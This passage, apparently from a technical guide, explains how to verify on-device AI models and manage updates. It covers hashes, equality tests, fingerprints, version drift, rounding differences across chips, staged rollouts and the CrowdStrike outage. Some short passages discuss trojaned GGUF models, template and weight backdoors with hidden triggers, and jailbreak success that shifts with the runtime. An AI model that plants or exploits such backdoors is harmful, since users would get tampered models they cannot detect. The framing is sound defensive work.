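#### Comparing hashes

A hash can identify a file even if the file has been renamed. On 29 November 2026, after Hugging Face had disabled the five malicious repositories, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Ollama still offered one of the models, and that its page showed 173 downloads. The German site did not have to download the model to identify it, because Ollama's manifest lists the SHA-256 hash of each file, and the hash of the weights file matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

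This method needs a list of known good or known bad files. An attacker can evade a list of bad hashes by changing one byte of the file. A list of good hashes is much stronger, but it will not include the many quantized versions that volunteers make. A user can sometimes check one of these by converting the original model with the same version of the same software and comparing the results. This would reveal a changed template or altered weights, but not a backdoor that quantization activates, because the user's own copy would contain it too.

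#### Testing whether two models answer alike

Without a hash to compare, a tester can give both models the same inputs and compare their outputs. A scam filter gives the same score each time it reads a message, apart from tiny differences between chips, so one clearly different score is enough to show that the models differ. A language model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to compare the distributions of answers.

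*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, in which the tester collects answers from a trusted reference model and from the model in question. The hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The study's measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity between answers within each set with the average similarity across the two:

discrepancy = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity across the sets

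Suppose the question allows only "yes" or "no", and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and the other model 60 percent. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the other model with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For identical models it would be 0. For longer answers, similarity can be the number of positions at which two texts have the same character or token.

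Chance makes the measured discrepancy differ slightly from 0 even for identical models, so the tester needs enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. The smaller the difference, the more answers the tester needs. A standard calculation for comparing two rates, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference, gives about 32 answers from each model to distinguish 90 percent from 60 percent, and about 3,800 to distinguish 90 percent from 88 percent.

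*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, which takes one answer per question from the model being tested and typically 100 from the reference model. The test ranks the single answer among the 100 by the probabilities the reference model assigns to them. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so if the ranks bunch together over many questions, the models differ. The tester needs the reference model's probabilities, but only answers from the model being tested.

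Both tests are meant for models that run on a company's servers, where the customer cannot see the file. On a laptop, checking the file against a trusted hash is faster and more conclusive, if such a hash exists. A legitimate quantized model also answers slightly differently from the full-precision original. With enough samples, an equality test would reject it, so the reference should be a trusted copy in the same quantized format.

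The false-alarm rate matters when many people run the test. At 5 percent, about 50 of 1,000 users with genuine copies would get a false warning. Lowering the rate reduces false warnings but requires more answers to detect the same difference.

#### Model fingerprints

A fingerprint is a small set of inputs that the tester chose because different models tend to produce different outputs for them. For a scam filter, these might be messages that score very close to its threshold, where even a small change in the weights could change its decision.

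If a changed model answers each input differently with probability q, and the inputs are independent, the chance that k inputs reveal the change is

1 − (1 − q)^k

The chance is 18 percent with 20 ordinary messages and q = 0.01, and 99 percent with 20 well-chosen messages and q = 0.2. These values of q are illustrations, and a tester would have to measure q for each model and each kind of change. The messages must stay secret, because an attacker who knows them can train a doctored model to give the expected answers. Unlike the watermarks in the previous section, fingerprints don't require the publisher to change the weights.

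### What testing cannot exclude

If a model misbehaves on a share p of messages, a tester needs about 3 ÷ p random messages for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once. That is about 300 messages for a fault that affects 1 message in 100, and about 3,000 for one that affects 1 in 1,000.

A backdoor can have a trigger that ordinary messages never contain. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word phrases. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years, and the trigger could be longer or not a phrase at all.

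Even unlimited testing on ordinary messages would not detect a doctored chat template. Unless the trigger is present, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original, and the weights are unchanged, so the model behaves the same. In this case, reading the template reveals the trigger. A backdoor in the weights can't be found by reading them in the same way, and no known method can prove that a large network contains no backdoor.

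If a scam filter makes no mistakes on 3,000 test messages, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 messages of the same kind. That limit doesn't apply to messages that trigger a backdoor, because the attacker who planted it writes them and can make them different from the test messages.

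## Version drift: when devices run different models

Version drift can happen without an attacker. Two devices can hold only genuine, correctly signed files and still give different answers, so a test result from one may not hold on the other.

### Four kinds of drift

| Kind of drift | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Over time on one device | An iPhone moves to iOS 27, and an app that has not changed starts to get different answers from Apple's model | Answers saved before the update |
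| Between devices on different versions | The phone has version 5 of the scam filter and the laptop still has version 4 | Comparing version numbers |
| Between variants that share a name | Chrome installs Gemini Nano with 4 billion weights on one computer and 2 billion on another | Comparing the files, since the names match |
| Between parts of one system | The filter has new weights but the threshold chosen for the old ones | A signed list of parts that the publisher tested together |

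Variants of a model can share a name but differ in architecture or training. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple's social_highlights_scorer model is a different network on Apple TV, with a single input. A ranking model from iOS 12 is still present in iOS 26, but Apple has retrained it.

A better model can perform worse if the device pairs it with parts made for an older version, such as a score threshold. Suppose version 5 of the scam filter scores the message about the parcel at 0.93 and no harmless message above 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Version 6 gives lower scores overall, 0.74 for the parcel message and at most 0.5 for harmless ones. The gap between the two groups is wider, and a threshold of 0.6 would separate them, but a device that still uses 0.8 lets the scam through.

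Such mismatches are possible because the parts of a system often reach the device separately. Some of Apple's models come with its operating systems, and others download separately. Agyemang and colleagues describe a third route, which lets Apple trial different variants on different devices. The US-English message filter's threshold for promotional messages, 0.85, is in a separate file from the weights.

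### Counting what an update breaks

Publishers usually judge a new model by its average score, which can rise even when some answers get worse. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a publisher tests both versions on the same 1,000 messages. The old model gets 800 right and the new one gets 840 right, but the new one gets 50 wrong that the old one got right.

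| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The new model repairs 90 answers and breaks 50, for a net gain of 40. Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways, so figures from different studies are not always comparable. Dividing the 50 broken answers by all 1,000 cases gives 5 percent, while dividing them by the 800 cases the old model got right gives 6.25 percent.

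If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would get 16 percent of the old model's 800 right answers wrong, which is 128 flips. A count of 50 therefore means that the models make many of the same mistakes.

#### Apple's MUSCLE study

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple and the University of California, San Diego, examined an arrangement many devices use, in which a base model has a separate adapter for each task. When the base model changed, the researchers trained a new adapter for each task by the same procedure as before. They then compared the old and new combinations of base model and adapter case by case, and divided the number of flips by the total number of cases.

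Llama 2 scored 72.9 percent on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and Llama 1, the previous generation of Meta's open model, scored 72.7 percent. Yet 10.3 percent of all answers flipped from right to wrong between the two. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, about 20 percent would have flipped. Flips were more common when the two versions were about equally good. From Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, accuracy more than doubled and only 2.5 percent of answers flipped.

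The researchers also counted cases in which both models were wrong but gave different wrong answers. They argued that people learn how a model behaves, including its mistakes, and work around them. Someone who knows that the filter always flags the bank's monthly notice will look for it among the warnings. If the next version flags a different harmless message, that habit no longer helps.

To reduce the flips, the researchers trained a "compatibility adapter" for the new base model, starting from a copy of the ordinary new adapter. For each token in the training text, training moves the adapter's predictions towards those of the new model if the adapter currently predicts the token correctly, and towards those of the old model if it doesn't. On HellaSwag, this cut the flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by about 40 percent, to 6.1 percent of answers.

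Accuracy also rose, to 79.5 percent, possibly because the adapter combined what the two models had learned. This explains some of the reduction in flips, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gets fewer previously right answers wrong. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one update it slightly increased flips. It also did not cover updates that change the tokenizer.

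The approach suits phones because the finished adapter is small and the device does not need to keep the old model. But training the adapter requires both models, so for a system model the publisher normally does the training.

#### Newer measurements

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips in more recent open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The table shows their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, two versions of Alibaba's model. These flip rates cover only the questions that the old model got right.

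| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Old model right | Of these, new model wrong | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +4.5 | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
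| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

The new model scored higher on all six tests, but it got wrong between 3 and 42 percent of the questions the old model had answered correctly, depending on the test. The highest rates came from multiple-choice tests on which both models did poorly. If guessing would get a quarter of the questions right and a model gets a third, as on GPQA, many of its right answers are lucky guesses, and a new model will not repeat all of them. The researchers turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so its normal results may differ.

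Sheng and Lu looked for signs that an answer would flip. On multiple-choice questions, most flips occurred where the old model had been unsure, but this link was weaker for mathematics and code. They then sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions back to the old model. In three selected updates, the better warning sign for each update caught between 29 and 40 percent of the flips, but overall accuracy clearly improved in only one, because the old model also undid some of the new model's improvements. A phone would have to store both models to do this.

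### When the prompt stays the same

Many apps control a model with a prompt, written instructions that the developer has tested and refined. The prompt usually stays the same when the model changes, which causes drift between parts of one system.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two prompts fixed and changed only the model. The task was to grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. The first prompt asked for the grade directly. The second asked the model to rate how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the researchers derived the grade from those ratings. The table shows how often the grade exactly matched a human's on one of the two datasets.

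| Model | Direct prompt | Question-list prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.1% | 56.4% |

Each update to the Qwen model worsened the results with the direct prompt. The question-list prompt did far worse with Qwen3, then had its best results with Qwen3.5. An app developer who checked only one of the two prompts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Repeated runs with Google's Gemini models varied by less than 0.1 points, so chance does not explain differences of this size. Llama's updates improved the results with both prompts, although the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 made some correct grades wrong.

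### Apple's system model

Apple's Foundation Models framework, introduced in 2025, lets apps use the language model that comes with the operating system. As with Android's AICore, all apps share one copy, and the model's publisher decides when it changes. Apple's developer log, *Foundation Models updates*, lists two new models in 2026, one with iOS 26.4 in the February entry and one with iOS 27 in the June entry. Both times Apple promised better instruction-following and told developers to test their prompts again, because the model changes when a person updates the system.

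People update iOS at different times, so users with the same version of an app may be split across three models, one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for later releases of iOS 26, and one for iOS 27.

Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* describes how to handle version drift. The developer watches the log for new models, records the current model's answers to each prompt, compares them with the new model's answers, and writes a second prompt if necessary. The app then checks the operating system version and picks the matching prompt.

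Developers have to record the older model's answers early, because Apple warns that this model is available for comparison only as part of its beta program, the test period before a release. A developer who misses that period could keep one phone on the old system. A fair comparison needs more than one saved answer per prompt, for the same reason that model-equality tests need many samples.

Apple's iOS version check has two weaknesses. A test for "iOS 26.4 or later" also succeeds on iOS 27, so the app gives the new model a prompt written for the previous one until the developer adds a new case. The check also can't distinguish between different models on the same iOS version. This matters if apps receive different models on an iPhone 17 Pro, which can run the 20-billion-weight AFM 3 Core Advanced, and an older phone with the 3-billion-weight version.

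Apple suggests that developers can keep prompts on a server, so that they can correct one without releasing a new version of the app. The app saves a copy for use offline. This can also cause drift, because a phone that installs iOS 27 and then goes offline may run the new model with the prompt saved for the old one. Storing prompts for several model versions together would avoid this, as long as the developer has written the new prompt before the user updates.

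#### The end of custom adapters

Until iOS 27, a developer could also train an adapter for Apple's model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the developer needed a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics card, 100 to 1,000 example conversations for a simple task or over 5,000 for a complex one, and Apple's permission to distribute the result. Each adapter took up about 160 MB.

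An adapter worked with only one version of the base model, so each toolkit contained the files for one range of system versions. To support several ranges, developers had to train an adapter with each toolkit, store them all on a server, and have each phone download the compatible one. Apple advised evaluating every adapter for every model version, including for safety. It also warned that training adapters, and retraining them after system updates, had demanding requirements.

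The base model had already changed once during the toolkit's test period. The last version of the toolkit, 26.0.0, does not work with iOS 27. When a developer whose apps used adapters asked on Apple's forum for a compatible version, the reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit* was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27."

An app feature that depended on an adapter therefore lost it on any phone that moved to iOS 27. Developers can still improve the prompt, give the model tools it can call for information, or use a different model. Since June 2026, the framework has accepted other language models, on the device or on a server. A developer who ships one decides when it changes, but users must download and store a whole model instead of a small adapter.

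### Chrome offers websites less information

A developer who uses Chrome's built-in model cannot follow Apple's procedure, because a web page cannot detect which version or size of Gemini Nano it is using and so cannot choose a prompt to match. Apple's check of the system version is indirect, but it does distinguish between the models that Apple has released.

Chrome also replaces the model while the browser is running, which Google calls a hot swap. Once the new version has downloaded, the next request from any page goes to the new model. A user who summarizes two articles in one sitting may get the first summary from the old model and the second from the new one. A request in progress during the swap may fail.

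A website could identify which model a device has by sending it a few fixed questions and comparing the answers with ones the developer had recorded. That would take time on every visit, and the developer would need recordings for every version and size. It is simpler to write one prompt that works acceptably with all of them and test it on computers that received different variants.

Adapters are less of a problem in Chrome because Google supplies both the adapters and the base model and can test them together before release.

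### Message filters that differ by region

A text message filter has to handle the language and kinds of message common in a country, so Apple ships different filters for different regions. Agyemang and colleagues found that these filters differ in design as well as weights.

The filters for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese are nine-layer networks that take a message's text directly. The US-English filter has 21 layers and takes text that another component has already converted into numbers. The researchers could not find that component, so they did not measure the US filter's ordinary accuracy. They tested the other filters on 20 messages.

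| Filter | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Indian English | 20 (100%) |
| Older filter from an iPhone with iOS 16.7 | 20 (100%) |
| Brazilian Portuguese, older design | 17 (85%) |
| Brazilian Portuguese, main filter | 11 (55%) |

The main Brazilian filter recognized only 10 percent of the promotional messages. It labelled almost everything "transactional".

Twenty messages are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A filter that gets all 20 right could have a true accuracy as low as 86 percent, and a filter that gets 11 right could have one between about 32 and 77 percent. The gap between the two filters is too large to be luck, but it may not reflect how the Brazilian filter performs on a phone in Brazil.

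The 55 percent accuracy figure is in doubt partly because the filter depends on a language component that Apple delivers separately. On the researchers' virtual iPhone, the filter at first failed to load because the component had not arrived, then loaded in a later session after the download. The researchers measured accuracy on a Mac, and they suspect that the language component did not work properly there. If so, the 55 percent resulted from drift between parts of one system rather than from a poor filter. The researchers also seem to have tested every filter on the same 20 messages, which would put a Portuguese filter at a disadvantage if the messages were in English.

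Even if the accuracy figures are wrong, Apple can learn little about the American filter from fixing or testing the Indian one, because the two designs take different inputs and can fail in different ways.

### The same file on different chips

Even two devices with byte-for-byte identical packages can give different answers. The explanation lies in how computers round numbers.

A chip stores decimal numbers with limited digits, so it has to round after each addition. Suppose it keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, the first sum is 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits, but a network adds up thousands of products at a time, and different chips and runtimes group them differently, so the same network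 can give slightly different results on different devices.

Whole numbers avoid this problem because their sum is the same in any order. Models with 8-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate results do most of their arithmetic in whole numbers. But after each sum the runtime has to rescale the result to fit into 8 bits, which involves rounding. If the rescaled value is 42.5, one routine may round it up to 43 and another to the nearest even number, 42.

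Each runtime contains several implementations of the same operation, called kernels, for different chips, and picks one when the model loads. A new version of the runtime or the operating system may bring a new kernel, so the results can change even when the phone and the package stay the same.

#### What the measurements show

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three kinds of Arm processor. The 32-bit model's outputs were identical on all four computers when they used the same set of kernels. Switching one computer to a different set changed the outputs for all 1,000 images, though no image got a different label. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs in every case. Two larger 8-bit models also gave identical outputs on two of the computers, even though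 those two used different instructions for the arithmetic.

*Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports that an 8-bit model's labels varied more between devices than a 32-bit model's. Shin ran the same file with the same scales on processors and a graphics chip from several makers. The 32-bit model gave every image the same label on every device. With the 8-bit model, two devices agreed on every image only when they used the same kernel. Otherwise, they agreed on 958 to 965 of 1,000 images.

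The two studies differ less than their titles suggest. In both, the results depended more on the kernel than on the chip. Some kernels round identically and others do not, and the studies tested different kernels. Shin's only perfectly matching pair was two different boards running different versions of the runtime, so a new chip or runtime does not necessarily change the results. Shin tested only one unit of each device.

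Roughly 4 percent of the images changed labels, but this did not affect accuracy because about as many labels became right as became wrong. A publisher who compares only average scores across devices would therefore miss these changes, just as they would miss negative flips after an update.

*MLVC* (2026), which describes a neural network for compressing video, found the same kind of differences between Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices. Its engineers had expected an 8-bit model to remove them, but some remained where the software converts between whole numbers and decimals, because the runtimes use different precision and rounding rules. Small disagreements can matter more in video compression than when a model only outputs a label, because one device encodes the video and another decodes it.

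Differences in rounding mostly affect close decisions. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compared text classifiers on one server graphics card and one server processor. Changing the device alone moved the outputs much less than quantizing the model did. Quantization changed only 1 label in 192 in one set of tests and 1 in 128 in another, and in both cases the original model's output had been very close to the decision boundary. In the scam filter, a message that scores 0.93 will be above the 0.8 threshold on any phone, but one that scores 0.8001 may not be.

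#### Larger failures

Besides rounding, differences between devices can also come from quantization formats, since accelerators often have their own. When Shin gave a Qualcomm accelerator a model that already included its quantization scales, the accelerator's software ignored them. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 75 percent to 0.5 percent. Another maker's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is inconvenient but much safer. Both accelerators worked when Shin used their makers' own quantization tools.

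The runtime may also use different kernels from the ones the developer requested. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular set for some of their tests, the runtime accepted the request but used another set without reporting a problem. They noticed only because they had logged which kernels ran, and they had to discard those results as evidence.

### The runtime changes language models more

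A language model is more sensitive to small differences than a classifier, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference in rounding can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five language models with six runtimes on the same graphics card. They kept the weights, prompts and 16-bit precision the same and always took the token with the highest score. In the most extreme case, a reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.5 percent of school mathematics problems with the reference runtime and 61.9 percent with Ollama. The model's answers differed between the two runtimes on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions.

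Besides rounding, the researchers traced differences to each runtime's default settings, such as those that adjust the scores before it picks a token. Developers can correct these defaults if they know about them. The same model solved 78.2 percent of the problems with llama.cpp, close to the reference. In most other combinations the runtimes were much closer, often within one or two points on this test.

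These experiments used a server card, but Ollama and llama.cpp are also common on laptops. A user who switches from one to the other may notice different answers and suspect a bad file, although the weights have not changed.

### What drift does to a safety test

Publishers test whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get around its training, and treats groups of people fairly. The results hold for the exact package, runtime and device tested. For any other combination they are only evidence, which gets weaker the more that combination differs from the one tested.

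Quantization is the best-studied change. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested whether a publisher can skip the safety tests if a quantized model still writes well. The paper measured quality and safety for 51 combinations of model and quantization method, and paired each quality measure with each safety measure. In all 36 pairings, better quality went with better safety for some models and with worse safety for others. Some quantized models kept their quality but became less safe, so a quality test could not replace a safety test.

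*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that some models refuse more after quantization and others refuse less, depending on the model and the method. Small random changes to the weights leave a model's average safety intact. A publisher cannot predict from an old model's results whether a new model will refuse more or less after quantization, so it has to measure the change.

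The runtime also affects how a model responds. Pape and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model with a standard set of prompts designed to get around safety training, and the share that succeeded varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the runtime changed.

Differences between devices can leave a model's average accuracy unchanged and still make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In Shin's tests, the changed labels cancelled out on average because some became right and others wrong. But if a model refuses 998 of 1,000 harmful requests on the phone where the publisher tested it, at most two of the decisions that change on another phone can be corrections. In any others, the model must now be answering a harmful request that it used to refuse. Very few decisions may change, since a well-trained model is seldom undecided about an obviously harmful request. Decisions on borderline requests are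 the most likely to change, and an attacker looking for a wording that works is searching among those requests.

A publisher can't run every test on every combination of model and device. Three versions of a model, each in two sizes, on five families of chips make 30 combinations, before counting prompts and adapters. The publisher can limit the work by running the full test on a few devices that represent the main chips and runtimes, and a smaller set of borderline requests on the rest. A large difference in results on the smaller set would show which of the remaining devices need the full test.

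For others to rely on the result, the publisher has to state what it tested. Several earlier examples show what that statement needs to include:

- the hash of the package that the device received, and the hashes of any adapters
- the prompt, the chat template and the threshold
- the runtime's version and the kernels that actually ran
- the chip and the version of the operating system

Pape and colleagues examined about 35,000 machine learning publications and found that few named the runtime used in the experiments.

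## Releasing, withdrawing and replacing an update

A publisher can't test every combination of model, runtime and chip in advance, so it discovers some faults only when real devices receive the update. In a staged rollout, the publisher limits the damage by sending the update to a small share of devices first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong.

### From the test bench to every device

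Suppose 10 million devices run version 5 of the scam filter. The publisher has finished version 6, which needs a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.8. A careful release could go like this:

1. The publisher tests the finished package on phones and laptops that represent the main chips and runtimes.
2. It offers version 6 to 1,000 devices chosen at random. Each device downloads the new package alongside the old one, checks the signature and specializes the model.
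3. Before switching, the device runs a few test messages that came with the package and compares the scores with the expected ones. If they differ too much, it stays on version 5 and reports the failure.
4. The device switches to version 6 but keeps version 5 in storage.
5. The publisher compares these devices with a random group still on version 5. After a fixed time, it widens the release or withdraws it.
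6. Once version 6 has proved stable, the devices delete version 5.

The test messages in the third step involve no personal data. They would expose a fault like the silent collapse in accuracy that Shin found on a Qualcomm accelerator, but there are too few of them to detect a small loss of accuracy.

### What a staged rollout can detect

The formula for fingerprint messages also gives the chance that at least one of n devices shows a fault that affects a share p of them:

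1 − (1 − p)^n

For a crash that affects 1 device in 10,000, this chance reaches 95 percent at about 30,000 devices.

| Share of the 10 million devices | Number of devices | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 crash | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1% | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

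The calculation assumes that the publisher chose the devices at random. If the publisher instead counts the first devices to update, most will be switched on, charged and on Wi-Fi. If a fault affects only one uncommon phone model, testing 100 phones of each model will reveal it sooner than waiting for that model to turn up in a random sample.

A new crash is also easy to overlook among existing ones. If version 5 already crashes on 10 devices in 10,000 and version 6 crashes on 11, the publisher needs about 1.6 million devices in each group to detect the difference reliably. Detecting it is much easier if crash reports name the part of the program that failed, because the publisher can then count only the crashes that involve the model.

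Accuracy is harder to monitor, because somebody has to label each answer right or wrong. Detecting a fall from 90 to 89 percent takes about 14,700 labelled answers in each group, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. When a filter runs privately on the device, few labels reach the publisher. If users correct it once in 1,000 messages, 14,700 labels require 14.7 million messages per group. The labels are also biased, because people are more likely to report a missed scam than a correct decision.

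The publisher needs far fewer labels if it runs both versions on the same messages. Suppose version 5 alone is right on 3 percent of all messages, and version 6 alone is right on 2 percent. About 3,900 messages are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy. People need to label only the 200 or so on which the versions disagree, because the others cannot show which version is better. The publisher can run this comparison on its own test messages before the release.

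Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. A publisher that runs a fresh test each day for ten days, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 40 percent chance of at least one. It should therefore decide in advance how many times to check and what result would stop the release.

### Monitoring without collecting messages

A device can report useful measurements that contain no message text, such as the number of crashes and failed loads, how long the model takes to answer, and how many messages the filter flags. If version 6 flags 9 percent of messages while the comparison group's version 5 flags 4 percent, the publisher knows that the filter's behaviour has changed, but not whether the extra warnings are correct. While a device has both versions, it can run both on each message and report only how often they disagree, though this doubles the computation.

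Even a count can reveal something private, such as whether a particular person received a scam message today. Randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, hides the individual answers. Each phone generates a random bit, like a coin toss. For heads it reports the truth, and for tails it generates another bit and reports "yes" or "no" at random. If a share p of the phones would truthfully report "yes", the share that actually does so is

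r = p ÷ 2 + 1/4

The publisher can therefore calculate p as 2r − 1/2. If 27 percent of phones report "yes", the true share is about 4 percent. A single "yes" proves little, because a quarter of the phones with nothing to report also send one. At this rate, the publisher needs about 20 times as many phones to get the same precision as it would if every phone reported truthfully.

Secure aggregation hides each phone's number but gives an exact total. Suppose phones A, B and C have counts of 2, 0 and 5. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 17 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 40 for B and C, the reports could be:

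- A: 2 + 17 + 8 = 27
- B: 0 − 17 + 40 = 23
- C: 5 − 8 − 40 = −43

The reports add up to 7, the true total, because the secrets cancel. Real systems also have to handle phones that disconnect before they report.

None of these methods measures accuracy, but a publisher can get fresh labelled messages elsewhere. It could keep subscribing to websites after the release, as Google's engineers did before release, and run each day's notifications through the current model.

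### Switching while the model is in use

Since a request in progress may fail when Chrome swaps models, as Google warns, a website should be ready to send it again.

A runtime could avoid the failure by letting the old model finish its answer before unloading it. Both models would then be in memory at once, and at 1.5 GB of weights each they would take 3 GB plus the key-value caches, which is a lot on a 12 GB phone. The simplest alternative is to wait until nobody is using the model.

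If a conversation continues after the swap, the new model has to process all of it again, because it can't use the key-value cache computed with the old weights. At 500 tokens a second, reprocessing a 4,000-token conversation would add a delay of 8 seconds.

The device also has to switch all the parts of a release together, because version 6 with version 5's threshold would let scams through. It can store the complete new set first and then change one record that identifies the current release. If the power fails during the update, the device restarts with version 5 or version 6, never a mixture.

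### Keeping the old model for a few days

During an update, Android's AICore can keep both the old and the new model for up to three days. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the phone can then return to the old version immediately if the new one "encounters an error", instead of downloading gigabytes again. The phone deletes the extra copy once the system confirms that the update is stable. 9to5Google (2026) reported this explanation on 2 May. Users had complained about AICore's storage use, which some put at as much as 11 GB, according to Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage*.

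Google does not define what counts as an error or a stable update. A phone can detect a model that fails to load or crashes, but it would have trouble detecting one that loads normally but performs slightly worse. Three days is probably long enough to find crashes but too short to measure a one-point fall in accuracy. The three days may also be shorter than the rollout. If a publisher widens a release over two weeks and discovers a fault on the tenth day, the first devices have already deleted the old model and need another full download.

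Developers who build on someone else's model can undo only their own changes. Apple points out that developers whose app gets its prompts from a server can try a new prompt on a small share of users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. They cannot do the same with Apple's model.

### How a data file disabled eight million computers

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a data file caused the crashes. The update contained no new program code.

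CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. To keep up with new attacks, the company regularly sends the program data files of patterns to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20.

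At first this did no harm. The early patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value. The file of 19 July included a pattern that required a particular value there. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed Windows.

Several checks had missed the mistake:

- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the last field.
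- The software that validated new files assumed that the program would supply 21 values.
- CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type with one test pattern, but did not put each later pattern through the program itself.
- It did not release these files in stages.

Linux and macOS computers do not use this file and were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the Windows machines were back online.

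CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values and has added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. New files go to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step. Customers can also choose where and when to install these files.

A small first stage would almost certainly have revealed the fault. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, so a release to 100 computers should have exposed it quickly.

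### Which lessons apply to weights

The faulty CrowdStrike file was not a model. CrowdStrike builds its AI models into full releases of its program, which also go through Microsoft's certification tests. But publishers that send models separately from their apps deliver them in much the same way as CrowdStrike delivered the faulty file.

An integrity check would not have helped, because the computers received the file that CrowdStrike meant to send. The validator missed the fault because it compared the file with a definition that did not match the program. A publisher could make the same mistake by checking a model package against the format's specification when devices have an older runtime that supports less of it. The publisher needs to load each new package in every runtime version still in use.

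The earlier files had also worked for months, but that was no evidence that a field they never used was safe. A model can also have parts that go unused. In a model that chooses different experts for different prompts, a damaged expert does no harm until a prompt selects it.

Falcon crashed the whole computer because it ran in the kernel, whereas a model usually runs in an ordinary program, so a bad package would more likely stop one app. But a bad model may crash nothing and keep giving plausible wrong answers, which a first stage of 100 devices would not reveal. In its new release stages, CrowdStrike also monitors for sudden increases in false alarms, which is closer to what a model's publisher needs to measure.

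Staging also delays the newest protection for computers in the last stage. CrowdStrike sends these files so often because attackers change their methods. If the publisher of the scam filter waits two days after each of the four stages in the table, 90 percent of devices do not get version 6 for at least eight days.

### Blocking old versions while keeping one to return to

A device should refuse old models, because an attacker may replay a genuine release with a known weakness. But the publisher may need devices to go back to an old model if the new one is faulty. An updater that accepts only a higher model version blocks both the attack and the publisher's rollback.

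The simplest solution is to number the publisher's approvals separately from the models. With The Update Framework, described earlier, the publisher signs numbered lists of the files that devices may install. Suppose list 13 introduced version 6 of the filter. To undo the release, the publisher signs list 14, which names version 5 again. Devices accept it because 14 is higher than 13. An attacker without the publisher's keys can only replay list 12, which devices will refuse.

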